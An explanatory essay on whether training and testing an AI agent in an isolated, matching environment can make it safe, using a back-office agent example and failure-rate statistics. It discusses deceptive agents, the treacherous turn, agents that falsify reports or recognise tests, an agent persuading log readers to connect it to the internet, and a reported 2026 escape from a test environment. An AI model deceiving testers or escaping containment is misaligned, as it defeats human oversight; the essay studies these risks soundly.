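# When training and testing an AI agent in a matching environment would be enough to make it safe

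## The argument that testing should be enough

An AI agent is a system that produces text and also takes actions, such as sending messages, running programs and moving money, and then responds to the results. Developers usually train and test an agent in an artificial setting before giving it real work. A common proposal for AI safety applies the same practice to the most capable systems. Developers would train a general agent, meaning one that chooses actions across many kinds of task, somewhere it can do no harm, test it there at length, and release it if it behaves well. People have long offered this as an answer to the fear that advanced AI could escape human control. It is a natural answer, since engineers treat cars and medicines in roughly the same way. The proposal works under four demanding conditions.

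Suppose a developer wants to sell an agent that runs the back office of a medium-sized firm. The agent will read the mail, deal with suppliers, pay invoices, keep the books, and write small programs when needed. The developer first builds a simulated company with two hundred invented employees, computer programs that act as suppliers, and a bank whose balances are entries in a database. The agent works there for the equivalent of many years. When it pays the wrong supplier or deletes a folder of contracts, nobody loses anything. Its mistakes become rare. After a final round of tests, a real company gives the agent its passwords.

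### The terms

An agent's *environment* is the world it acts in and receives observations from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, uses the word for a world in which developers train or evaluate an agent, not for the software that runs the agent for customers. An agent that is still learning makes mistakes, which could do irreversible harm in live databases, websites and financial systems. Developers therefore give it what the handbook calls a "faithful replica", which must match the real system while letting the agent fail and recover without such harm.

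A *policy* is the rule by which the agent turns what it has observed into actions. In a modern agent, the rule is encoded in the *weights*, the billions of numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. A policy π gives the probability π(*a* | *h*) of taking action *a* after a history *h* of observations and earlier actions. The history matters. If the office agent accepts a forged change of bank details on Monday and pays the invoice on Thursday, neither step looks wrong alone. For this reason, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, developers cannot judge an agent from a single response as they might a chatbot. They need an environment in which it acts over many steps.

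A *loss function* gives each stretch of behaviour a number, and lower is better. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, which *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* (Victoria Krakovna, 2018) defines as the framework in which an agent interacts with an environment and receives some sort of reward signal. A loss is that reward with the sign reversed. The office developer might add one point to the loss for a late payment and a hundred for money sent to a thief. The agent receives no penalty for anything the developer forgets to include.

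*Training* changes the weights to reduce the average loss. *Testing* keeps the weights fixed and measures the loss. *Deployment* means using the agent where its actions have real consequences.

A *distribution* is the range of situations an agent might face and how often each comes up. Two settings can contain the same situations but have different distributions. Suppose one invoice in a thousand is forged in the simulated company and one in fifty in the real firm. The agent handles honest invoices perfectly but pays every forgery, losing 100 points each time. Its average loss per invoice is 100/1000 = 0.1 in the simulation and 100/50 = 2 in the real firm, which is twenty times as much with the same policy and loss function. A difference between the testing and deployment distributions is called a *distribution shift*. Samples are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., when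 each one comes separately from a single unchanging distribution.

The phrase "test environment" can be confusing because it has two nearly opposite meanings. In the office example, it means the simulated company, where the developer examines the agent before release. In machine learning papers, it often means situations that the agent never met in training, which stand in for deployment. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) use it in this second sense in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, so their test environments correspond to the real firm in the office example, not the simulated company. They trained agents on a limited number of environments and then moved them to new ones, where agents that had performed perfectly in training could fail dangerously. On small boards of squares, averaging several models or adding a classifier that blocks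 dangerous moves considerably reduced the number of catastrophes. In CoinRun, a more demanding video game, similar remedies made no significant difference, but disagreement among the models helped predict a catastrophe a few steps ahead, early enough to call a human.

### How training differs from deployment

People speak of training and deployment as two phases, but several properties change between them, and they need not change together.

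| | Training | Testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Change constantly | Stay fixed | Usually stay fixed |
| Mistakes | Cheap and expected | Cheap and informative | Possibly costly |
| Contact with the world | Little or none | Little or none | Full |
| Situations | The developer chooses them | The developer chooses them, sometimes to differ from training | The world supplies them, and they drift |

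Every row has exceptions. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, continued training while people were using it. A robot can break an expensive arm during its first week of learning. OpenAI let WebGPT, an early question-answering system, browse the live web during training. A company may also use a half-trained model internally because it is already useful, so whether the model counts as in training or in deployment depends on the measure.

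The situations an agent faces can also change during training. An office agent faces decisions about payroll only once it has learned to open the accounting system. Developers encourage such changes deliberately when they order tasks from easy to hard, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends because it greatly reduces the amount of practice an agent needs. Starting with easy tasks doesn't weaken the safety argument as long as the final test uses the right mix of tasks, because the argument is about the policy that training ends with.

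People disagree about how misleading the two-phase picture is. Krakovna and Jan Leike, both AI safety researchers, reviewed a list of assumptions behind safety work on current systems and judged this one harmless because it is useful for prototyping safety methods and not difficult to generalise from. Others think the most dangerous shift may come during training, when a more intelligent agent starts to consider plans that had never occurred to it, and that it is therefore a mistake to focus on the day of release. Defenders of the distinction answer that an agent will probably acquire its general abilities, and most of its goals, before it does any consequential work, so the move from training to deployment still deserves separate attention. Both sides can be right about different agents, so anyone making an argument about "training" and "deployment" has to specify which of the properties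 in the table it relies on.

### The safety test objection

The proposal entered the philosophical literature as a reply to Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), John Danaher reduced Bostrom's case to three premises: the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else; almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal; and agents with very different final goals would still tend to gather resources, including those people need to live.

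Critics of Bostrom can accept all three premises and still resist his conclusion by proposing to test the machine first. Danaher first called this the "safety test objection" in a blog post, then the "empirical testing" objection in the paper. Its steps are as follows.

1. Developers can keep the agent in a safe, controlled environment, which the literature calls a "box".
2. The box can contain a simulation that recreates real-world situations.
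3. Developers can repeat their trials in the box as often as they need to.
4. If the agent seems benevolent throughout those trials, the developers have good reason to believe that it is benevolent.
5. They may therefore release it.

The argument depends mainly on its fourth step, an induction from how the agent seems to how it is. Danaher adds the qualification that the experimental environment has to be "ecologically valid", a term from psychology for a laboratory set-up that resembles ordinary life closely enough for its results to apply there. In a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he wrote that the box would have to replicate the problems and dynamics of the real world.

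Bostrom replied that good behaviour in the box helps both friendly and unfriendly agents get out. He called the unfriendly agent's later change of conduct the "treacherous turn". Danaher worried about how much ordinary evidence people would have to discard if they accepted this reply, but he did not claim that his objection refuted it.

Another version of the objection relies on the agent being weak instead of boxed: engineers could watch it before it becomes very capable, discard every version that misbehaves, and let only the well-behaved ones grow stronger. Besides the theoretical problem, this has a practical one, which is that filtering works only if some of the candidates are good. Nobody writes a sorting program by generating random code and keeping whatever sorts, because random code would almost never sort anything.

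### Two barrels

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings did much to found the study of AI alignment, answered Danaher with a point from elementary statistics. If you draw tickets at random from a barrel, you can infer, within calculable limits, what further draws from that barrel will look like, but you have no such guarantee about a second barrel. In the office example, every simulated working day is a draw from the first barrel and every day at the real firm is a draw from the second. Ten thousand good days in the simulation support a statistical claim about the next simulated day. To conclude anything about the real firm, the developer needs a further reason to think that the barrels hold the same mixture.

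The point alone proves less than it may seem to. Yudkowsky granted that draws from one barrel can be informative about another when the two are similar, and that a sceptic could split any experience into two barrels. For example, a sceptic could separate measurements of the electron's mass made before 1 January 2017 from those made after it, but no reasonable physicist would think the date matters. He claimed, however, that there are substantive grounds for expecting a difference when an agent grows more capable or moves from a box into the world. He wrote that people who expect alignment to be hard would rate their surprise at about 1 on a scale from 1 to 10 if an AI that behaved well in development turned out badly afterwards.

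Some theories have passed tests for a long time and then failed outside the tested range. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Newtonian mechanics. The theory succeeded in one domain after another for two centuries, but anyone who relied on it to steer a cargo at close to the speed of light would have missed the target. The only warnings were a few small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The example supports Yudkowsky's side, but it also shows that much of the theory's success carried over, since Newton's equations still work for nearly everything that people build.

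*Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, a talk from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes a plan to define many environments, each with its own synthetic training data, and check whether a training process fails in any of them. A process that passes will, with high probability, also succeed in further environments from the same distribution. The speaker acknowledges that the process has to succeed in the real world, so the designers have to work backwards to a distribution from which the real world could plausibly have come.

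The objection to relying too heavily on the difference between test and real settings is that every engineer faces it. A manufacturer's crash-test car is practically a copy of the car on the road. Satellites are harder to test, because a vacuum chamber on the ground still has gravity in it and nobody wants to run the chamber for four years to find the faults that appear in year four. Many satellites still work the first time. So the argument that we can only test an agent where it isn't dangerous is weak until someone names the feature of the dangerous setting that should change the result. The usual candidate is that an AI agent, unlike a satellite, may notice which setting it is in.

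### The comparison with car safety

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) wished that AI safety research could be more like car safety research. Companies crash test cars to get an imperfect but useful picture of what a real crash would do. Drivers then try the car on quiet roads, where they would probably notice a faulty steering wheel. If a defect is missed, the worst case is usually a handful of accidents and a recall. Testing works in much the same way for medicine, software and most research on what AI can do. For example, a company can find out whether a system transcribes speech reliably before building a product on it. Some safety problems, such as abusive language, are also fairly straightforward to test for.

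Even cars fit the pattern only if the manufacturer doesn't cheat on the test. The University of Oxford's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* describes the diesel emissions scandal, in which regulators limited measured pollution but had no rule against artificially lowering it during the test. The cars had no intentions of their own, but car makers designed them to do this, and the discovery led to a recall of 8.5 million cars in Europe alone.

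Karnofsky gives four reasons why a clean result from an AI test could mislead, each with a nickname.

The *Lance Armstrong problem* is named after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until investigators found that he had run a sophisticated doping operation. Suppose the office developer changes the training to discourage falsified reports, and the testers then find fewer of them. The agent may have become more honest, but it may also have become better at falsifying reports or at working out when someone will check.

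In the *King Lear problem*, an agent behaves well as long as people can correct it. Lear judged his daughters by their conduct while he was still deciding what each would inherit, and learned how they would treat him otherwise only after he had given the kingdom away. A developer can observe an agent that people can switch off, but cannot safely give it irreversible control to test how it would behave. Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, regards this lack of a safe and direct test as the most central challenge in the subject.

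The *lab mice problem* is the difficulty of studying dangerous behavior in AI systems that are not yet capable enough to show it. When Karnofsky wrote, hardly any AI system could deceive or manipulate its supervisors well enough to be worth studying, and he compared the research to studying human medicine with only mice to experiment on. He expected the difficulty to pass, and it largely has, since researchers can now study deception in capable agents directly. He also worried that abilities might advance faster than the research, and that problem is harder to resolve.

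The *first contact problem* concerns agents far beyond human ability. Such agents might coordinate with each other so well that using one to supervise another is pointless, or reason with concepts that no person could learn. Methods that worked on human-like systems could then fail without visible signs. Karnofsky did not claim confidence either way about how likely this is.

He closes with an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra that closely fits the office agent. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without résumés or references, using an interview or work trial that the child designs. Some applicants want to help, some want to please, and some want the money, but all of them can pass a test that an eight-year-old would think of.

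### The argument and its four conditions

These objections target different parts of the argument, which is easier to see when the argument is numbered. The four conditions that come first are drawn from separate parts of the literature.

1. **Isolation condition.** Nothing the agent does during training or testing can cause serious harm outside the test.
2. **Correspondence condition.** The situations that the agent meets in deployment come from the same distribution as those it met in testing.
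3. **Loss condition.** The loss function scores behaviour correctly on everything that matters, so that low loss means acceptable behaviour.
4. **Capability condition.** The agent can do nothing that its human developers could not understand, judge and contain.
5. Over a large number of situations in the test environment, one fixed policy achieved low loss, and the developers release that same policy.
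6. Therefore the developers can train and test the agent without serious harm, and it will very probably go on behaving acceptably in deployment.

Danaher's version already contains most of this. The controlled box is the isolation condition, and the demand for ecological validity is a looser form of the correspondence condition. The loss condition is implicit in the phrase about testing for benevolence, where he assumes that the testers can recognise benevolence. His five steps don't limit how clever the agent may be, and Bostrom's reply relies on this omission.

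The barrels bear only on correspondence, while Karnofsky's problems affect different parts of the argument. A falsified report that fools the testers violates the loss condition, because the score rewards appearing honest. The first contact problem violates the capability condition outright. The King Lear problem puts isolation and correspondence in conflict, because a test that gives the agent real power is no longer isolated, and one that gives it pretend power may no longer correspond to deployment. The lab mice problem bears on premise 5, since the system that passed the test is weaker than the one people will end up using. An agent that keeps learning after release raises the same difficulty, because within a few months the real firm may be running a policy that nobody examined.

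Premise 5 is also the only one that a good test score can establish. Ten thousand good days in the simulated company do not show how many forged invoices the real firm receives, or whether the price list left out something that the firm's employees care about. The developer has to look at real firms to find that out. A bad result can refute some of the other premises, as when the office agent finds an open network connection and emails a real supplier.

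## What follows if all four conditions hold

Suppose the four conditions hold exactly and the developer of the office agent has frozen its weights. If the agent then passes every test, the results support a precise upper limit on how often it will fail in deployment. That limit is never zero, and getting it low enough to be acceptable for catastrophic failures takes a great deal of testing.

### From clean tests to a failure rate

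An *episode* is one complete run of the agent, for example one working day at the simulated company. Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails in an episode, and suppose it gets through *n* test episodes without failing. The argument from the tests to deployment has four steps.

1. An episode is a sequence of observations and actions. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of each observation and each action, given everything that came before. The correspondence condition makes the observation probabilities the same in testing and deployment, and the frozen policy does the same for the action probabilities. Every possible episode is therefore exactly as likely in deployment as in testing.
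2. Under the loss condition, the testers record a failure whenever one occurs. The same *p* therefore governs both the test record and the deployed agent.
3. If the episodes are independent, the probability of *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−*pn*).
4. If *p* were 3/*n* or more, that probability would be at most e⁻³, or about 0.05.

After *n* episodes without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, proves a more general version, and statisticians call this case the rule of three. Doctors have used it for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it when many were reporting series of keyhole operations with no complications. They credited the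 formula to Hanley and recommended it for more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out an injury rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out lower rates.

The rule of three is a close approximation even for small tests. It gives 300 as the number of clean prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers at this confidence, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 are enough.

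| Clean test episodes | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures at that rate in a million deployed episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |

The office agent's ten thousand good days belong in the second row. They are consistent with a failure rate of 0.0003, so a product that works a million days for its customers could fail about 300 times. That may be fine if the failures are late payments, but not if a failure means that the agent empties the firm's accounts.

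The 300 is an upper limit, not a forecast. The 95% means that if *p* were above 3/*n*, fewer than one test programme in twenty would find no failures. To forecast the number of failures, the developer also needs an opinion, formed before the tests, about how common bad agents are. If every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes's theorem gives about 100 expected failures in the million days. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance, gives about 50. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns about this disagreement, and adds that a 95% limit that looks cautious can backfire when people use it in later predictions or decisions.

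### How much testing a catastrophe requires

If nobody can correct a failure afterwards, the developer wants the expected number of such failures over the agent's whole working life to be far below one. Suppose the target is 0.01 failures in *N* deployed episodes. The expected number is *N* × *p*, and the tests show only that *p* is below 3/*n*, so 3*N*/*n* must be at most 0.01, which requires at least 300*N* clean tests. If a thousand firms use the office agent for 250 days a year, the developer needs 75 million clean simulated days to cover one year of deployment.

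The developer can get by with fewer tests by instead limiting how often the whole procedure of testing, releasing after a clean record and then deploying would end in disaster. That happens when an agent passes all *n* tests and then fails at least once in *N* deployed episodes. This combination is unlikely when *n* is much larger than *N*, because an agent that fails often will rarely pass the tests, and one that fails rarely will probably not fail after release either. Its probability is (1 − *p*)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ], which is at most *N*/(e*n*), or about 0.37*N*/*n*, for any value of *p*. Keeping that below 1% takes about 37*N* clean tests. This calculation doesn't require an assumption about how common bad agents are, but it measures the risk of the procedure and is less informative about the particular agent that has just passed.

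On either calculation, the developer must test the agent many times more than customers will use it. Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, the probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

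Simulated hours are much cheaper than flying hours, and a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent side by side, which makes it easier to accumulate enough test time. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They agreed that fast computers had made very extensive testing feasible, but added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the "oracle", the mechanism that decides whether each run was a failure, are completely trustworthy. In the office example, these are doubts about the correspondence condition and the loss condition. A simulator that produces 75 million days overnight makes the statistics easy, but it doesn't make those conditions any easier to establish.

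### Average loss

The rule of three treats every failure alike and applies only to a spotless record. Developers often have a graded score instead, with some bad episodes in it. *Hoeffding's inequality* covers this case. It limits how far the average of *n* independent numbers can stray from its expected value, provided each number lies within a known range. If every episode has a loss between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

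expected loss ≤ average test loss + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, derives this bound for a single rule chosen without looking at the test data. With *n* = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.012. Halving the margin requires four times as many tests.

A margin of 0.012 can still allow serious losses. In the office developer's scoring, an agent loses 100 points for sending money to a thief. Suppose that is the most it can lose in an episode. The developer has to divide every loss by 100 to fit the formula, so the margin in the original units is 1.2 points per episode. If an agent has a perfect average in 10,000 tests, this bound still allows it to send money to a thief about once in 80 days. The rule of three, applied to the same record, limits such losses to about once in 3,300 days.

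The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variation in losses, while losses vary little when failures are rare. The same textbook gives a sharper bound for yes-or-no failures. For ten failures in 10,000 episodes, an observed rate of 0.001, the upper bound on the true rate is about 0.0024. But all these formulas need a ceiling on the loss. If the loss from a failure has no known upper limit, the average test loss places no limit on the expected loss, and the developer has to go back to estimating how often such a failure might happen.

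### Choosing among candidates

The derivation assumed one agent. In practice, developers train many versions and release the one with the best results, which gives chance more opportunities to produce an undeserved clean record. Suppose there are *k* candidates, all complete before the tests begin. The probability that some candidate with a failure rate of at least ε passes *n* tests is at most *k* × e^(−ε*n*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a new limit on the failure rate:

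ε = ln(*k*/0.05) / *n*.

With one candidate, this reduces to the rule of three, since ln(1/0.05) is about 3. With 10,000 tests, going from one candidate to 100 raises the limit from 0.0003 to 0.00076. A million candidates raise it only to about 0.0017, because it grows with the logarithm of *k*. Hoeffding's margin needs the same correction, with ln(*k*/δ) in place of ln(1/δ).

The penalty becomes enormous when a developer counts the training episodes as tests. Training selects one policy from all those that the weights could encode, so every one of them is a candidate. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, and by this formula a limit of 0.0003 would take about 37 trillion clean episodes. Real networks do much better than this worst-case count suggests, but they can still do well on the training episodes and badly on new ones.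 *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* gives the example of a program that learns to predict from students' ID numbers whether they were born on an even or an odd day. If the program can memorise anything, it makes no errors on the students it has seen and can only guess about the rest. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* reports that agents trained on simple video games strongly overfitted to their training levels. A developer therefore needs fresh episodes for the final test.

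A repaired agent also counts as a new candidate. If the office agent fails on day 6,000 and the developer retrains it, the record from the first 5,999 days applies only to the old version. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system, and that another long run without failure seems to be the only way to become confident in the repair.

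A developer who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good can still use the rule of three if there have been no failures. If the developer tolerates some failures, a further correction is needed, because each check is another chance for the results to look good by luck. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) constructed an upper limit on the probability that the next episode will reveal a *new kind* of failure. They focused on new kinds because developers can often fix or plan for those they have already seen. The limit holds at all times simultaneously, so a developer can stop whenever it falls low enough. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than a standard estimate that did not correct for repeated checking.

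### What counts as one test

Independence is harder to achieve than to assume, and without it *n* is no longer a reliable measure of how much evidence there is. An extreme example is tossing a fair coin once and writing the result down 10,000 times. The average is then either 0 or 1, which is half a unit from the true value no matter how many times the result is written down.

Test sets can overlap with the training data more than they appear to. When ten newspapers print nearly the same article about each event, randomly splitting the articles between training and testing puts most test events in the training data too. The simulated company may have a similar problem. If its 10,000 days all come from 50 templates with the names and amounts changed, the developer may have something closer to 50 independent tests than 10,000. Even if the agent passes every test, the rule of three would then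 give a 95% upper bound of about 6% on its failure rate.

Published safety results often leave *n* unclear in this way. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines reports of zero or near-zero outcomes from several AI companies. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs on a single task, while an Anthropic figure counted tasks on which the model had up to 30 attempts each. Neither number can be used directly as *n*. A "0%" reported without a denominator and a rounding rule is worse, because the actual count may not have been zero.

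Memory also makes testing harder. If the office agent remembers previous days, its 10,000 simulated days are one long episode, and *n* is 1. To test it properly, the developer would have to start many copies from the beginning and run each for as long as a customer will use it. Otherwise, the agent's count of days worked will eventually exceed any count reached in testing.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how much the conclusions from a safety test depend on what carries over from one attempt to the next. Suppose a dangerous task has four milestones, and evaluators start an agent ten times at each milestone without it ever getting past any of them. If each failed attempt in deployment would send the agent back to the start, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at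 most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts.

A hidden common cause can create a similar problem. Suppose two steps each succeed exactly when the deployment has the same unseen feature, and 1% of deployments have it. Someone who treats the steps as independent will estimate the chance of completing both at 1 in 10,000, but it is 1 in 100. A limit on the average success rate is therefore not enough. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues require the limit to hold after every possible history, and they note that their tests do not check whether it does.

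### Why the agent's goals drop out

These calculations don't depend on what the agent wants. This is surprising, since much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents that behave well while secretly pursuing something else. But an agent's goals affect the world only through its actions. A frozen policy gives the same probabilities of action whenever the same history occurs, and exact correspondence makes each history as common in deployment as in testing, so the distribution of behaviour is also the same.

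An office agent might plan to behave honestly until it sees some sign that the money is real, and then steal it. If the sign never appears in testing, exact correspondence implies that it never appears in deployment, so the agent keeps pretending for as long as anyone uses it. If the sign appears on one day in a thousand in deployment, it appears equally often in testing. Over 10,000 days of testing, the agent would see the sign about ten times on average, and the probability that it would never see it, and so pass without stealing, is about 1 in 22,000.

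An agent could also steal at random, without relying on a sign, say on one day in a million. It would have about a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests and about a 63% chance of stealing at least once over a million days of deployment. This does not contradict the guarantee, which already allowed for 300 failures. Pretending gives the agent no advantage over an honest agent that makes equally rare mistakes, and more tests reduce the risk from both at the same rate.

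Yudkowsky argued in his reply to Danaher that if someone is going to handle a billion-dollar transaction for you on Wednesday, you learn almost nothing by asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday, because an honest man and a con man would both hand them over. Under exact correspondence, Tuesday's transactions would also be worth a billion dollars, and he could not distinguish them from Wednesday's, so a con man who meant to steal on Wednesday would steal on Tuesday. Bostrom's treacherous turn likewise requires a difference between the box and the world that the agent can act on. Bostrom's reply to the safety test objection is therefore best understood as denying the correspondence condition, not as showing that induction from tests fails when that condition holds.

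To infer deployment behaviour from tests, Kaur requires a large enough sample, test inputs that represent deployment, and evidence that the model has a real safety property and hasn't merely learned to pass. By the same reasoning, the last requirement is unnecessary when the tests are fresh and the correspondence is exact, because an agent that has learned to pass in every situation it could meet has learned to behave well in deployment. The requirement matters again if the correspondence is only approximate.

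Some researchers hope to approach this ideal by training an agent in a wide range of invented worlds, so that the real world is just another of them. Others doubt that this could work for any agent capable enough to be useful, since almost any text from the internet would reveal the year and much else about where the agent is. Both sides accept that an agent with no way to tell the settings apart cannot choose to misbehave in only one of them.

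### How the conditions depend on each other

The argument needs three of the four conditions, since its conclusion can fail if any one of them is dropped and the others are kept. Without isolation, the office agent can empty a real bank account in its first week of training. Without correspondence, it can pay forgeries of a kind that the simulated suppliers never sent. Without the loss condition, it can pass every test while deleting customer complaints that nobody thought to count. The argument doesn't need the capability condition, because the four steps of the derivation use only the probabilities of observations and actions, and so work for an agent of any intelligence.

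The capability condition mainly helps people establish the other three. They can contain an agent if they understand how it might escape, score its work correctly if they can tell good work from bad, and build a matching test if they can anticipate the situations it will get into. On this view, limited capability serves only as evidence for the other conditions, so a developer who could establish them in some other way would not need it.

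The capability condition is worth listing separately, even though calculating the failure rate doesn't require it, because it affects whether an agent that rarely fails is safe to use. The guarantee always leaves some failures possible. If people can understand and contain anything the agent does, they can repair the damage from all 300 failures in a million days, but otherwise one of those failures may be one that nobody gets the chance to repair.

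The remaining conditions also affect each other. Correspondence makes the loss condition easier to meet, because the loss function only has to be correct for situations that arise. A break in isolation can undermine the loss condition, because an agent that can reach the computers running the test could alter the record of its failures.

Isolation and correspondence are compatible in principle, because isolation concerns what the agent's actions affect and correspondence concerns what the agent observes. A letter to a simulated supplier harms nobody, and the reply could be word for word what a real supplier would write. In practice the two conflict, as in the King Lear problem. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points to a further difficulty, that advanced agents may recognise an artificial environment as a test and behave harmlessly until it is over.

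### Premises that usually go unstated

Engineers who certify critical software set stricter requirements than most people who propose to test an AI. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on certifying such software, requires that the software be exactly the same throughout the test, with no updated versions, that the operating conditions and the distribution of inputs exactly match the intended future use, and that the oracle for detecting failures be perfect. These three requirements closely resemble premise 5, the correspondence condition and the loss condition.

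Keeping the policy frozen is probably the requirement that developers break most casually. New weights are an obvious change, but a new system prompt, a longer memory or access to another program can also alter what the agent does after a given history. If the developer adds a payment tool after the final test, the agent is no longer the one that was tested.

The sample must also be large enough to support the claim. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model gives harmful answers once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. After 520 clean prompts, the odds in favour of the worse hypothesis are 77% of what they were. A test of that size therefore hardly helps to decide between the two, although it would be easily enough to rule out a rate of 1%.

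Finally, the developer must not release an agent that fails, though they may be tempted to explain the failure away. Suppose the office agent pays one thief in 10,000 days, and the developer decides that the simulator had made the forgery unrealistically good, deletes the episode, and reports a clean record. Keeping the failure would have raised the limit only from about 0.0003 to 0.00047. Deleting it means choosing the rule for passing after seeing the result, so the original 95% confidence no longer applies. Such a rule needs its own calibration, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note.

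### Sufficient but not necessary

The four conditions, together with these further premises, are sufficient for the guarantee, but they are not necessary for an agent to be safe. An agent that was never tested, or that passed a poor test, may still behave well. When a condition fails, the developer loses a reason for confidence but has not learned that the agent is dangerous. Weaker conditions can support weaker guarantees, for instance when no situation is more than a known number of times as common in deployment as in testing.

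The distinction between sufficient and necessary also matters for the test. Some researchers who study how to use untrusted models safely have argued that training on a set of examples can achieve nothing that testing on the same examples could not. They reason that if good performance on the examples guarantees a desirable model, a developer can just test for good performance, and that if a bad model performs as well as a good one, training can't turn the bad one into the good one because their scores don't differ.

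The first half of this argument doesn't cover the case where every model that performs well is desirable, but some desirable models perform badly. Suppose one coding model writes correct programs and another hides a back door in each program it writes. The developer tests whether the models can supply a computer-checkable proof of correctness with every program. Both fail because neither has learned to write such proofs, so the test alone can't distinguish them. The developer then trains both to supply proofs. Both are now safe to use for this purpose, because anyone who receives a program can run the checker and discard the program if it doesn't pass.

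A developer can therefore choose a standard that many harmless agents would fail, as long as every agent that meets it is acceptable and training can produce one that does. In the coding example, the standard also relaxes two of the four conditions. The checker examines each program when it arrives, so the programs requested in deployment don't have to resemble those in the test. It also works just as well on programs that no human could follow. But someone still has to specify correctly what each program should do, which is another form of the loss condition.

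## Isolated testing

While the office agent is still learning, its developer has no clean record to rely on, so the test itself must be built to protect the outside world. This is why the argument needs the isolation condition. The leading AI companies had serious trouble meeting that condition in 2026.

### What isolation requires

A test is isolated if no sequence of actions the agent is able to take could affect the outside world in a way that does serious harm.

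*E* doesn't have to be empty, and in practice it never is. A simulated company uses electricity, takes up staff time and leaves records that people read. But *E* has to include combinations of effects, because one mistaken email to a small supplier is a nuisance, while a hundred thousand could shut the supplier down.

The definition uses the worst effect instead of the average because training passes through many policies, and nobody knows beforehand what each will try. OpenAI adopted a standard of this kind in 2026. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, the company now requires the limits on an agent's access to hold even against sustained and sophisticated attempts to get past them. A penalty in the loss function can't replace such limits, because training applies the penalty only after the agent has escaped.

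Isolation keeps mistakes harmless and lets developers repeat a trial as often as they like from the same starting point. A test can have either benefit without the other. If the office agent asks a real supplier for a discount, it does no harm, but the supplier will remember the request, so the next trial will be different. A test that sends real spam from a fresh account each time is easy to repeat but does some harm on every run. The rule of three depends on repetition because it assumes many independent episodes.

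### The network, people and later use

Disconnecting a computer from the network closes the most obvious way out, but an AI system could still escape by influencing people. In reply to tgb's (2021) post on the online forum LessWrong, *Is keeping AI "in the box" during training enough?*, a user called jimrandomh wrote that people would probably read a powerful system's log files, and that the system could use the logs to persuade them to connect it to the internet. He added that a far more advanced system might have thoughts that contain beings with moral standing. The isolation condition doesn't cover harm to these beings, because it would happen inside the box.

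The agent's outputs can also have effects after the test is over. Suppose the office agent writes a program for sorting invoices, and the developer installs it on the firm's real computers. The program can now delete real files, even though the agent was never connected to anything outside the test. The developer can't block every output, because a test is pointless unless someone learns whether the agent passed. The trained weights are an output too, and releasing the agent means using them.

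### How isolation held in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. AISI had an incident of its own while testing an Anthropic model. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing without their usual safeguards escaped their test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed those jobs one by one. It reported that the stricter security had brought great cost and delay to its research.

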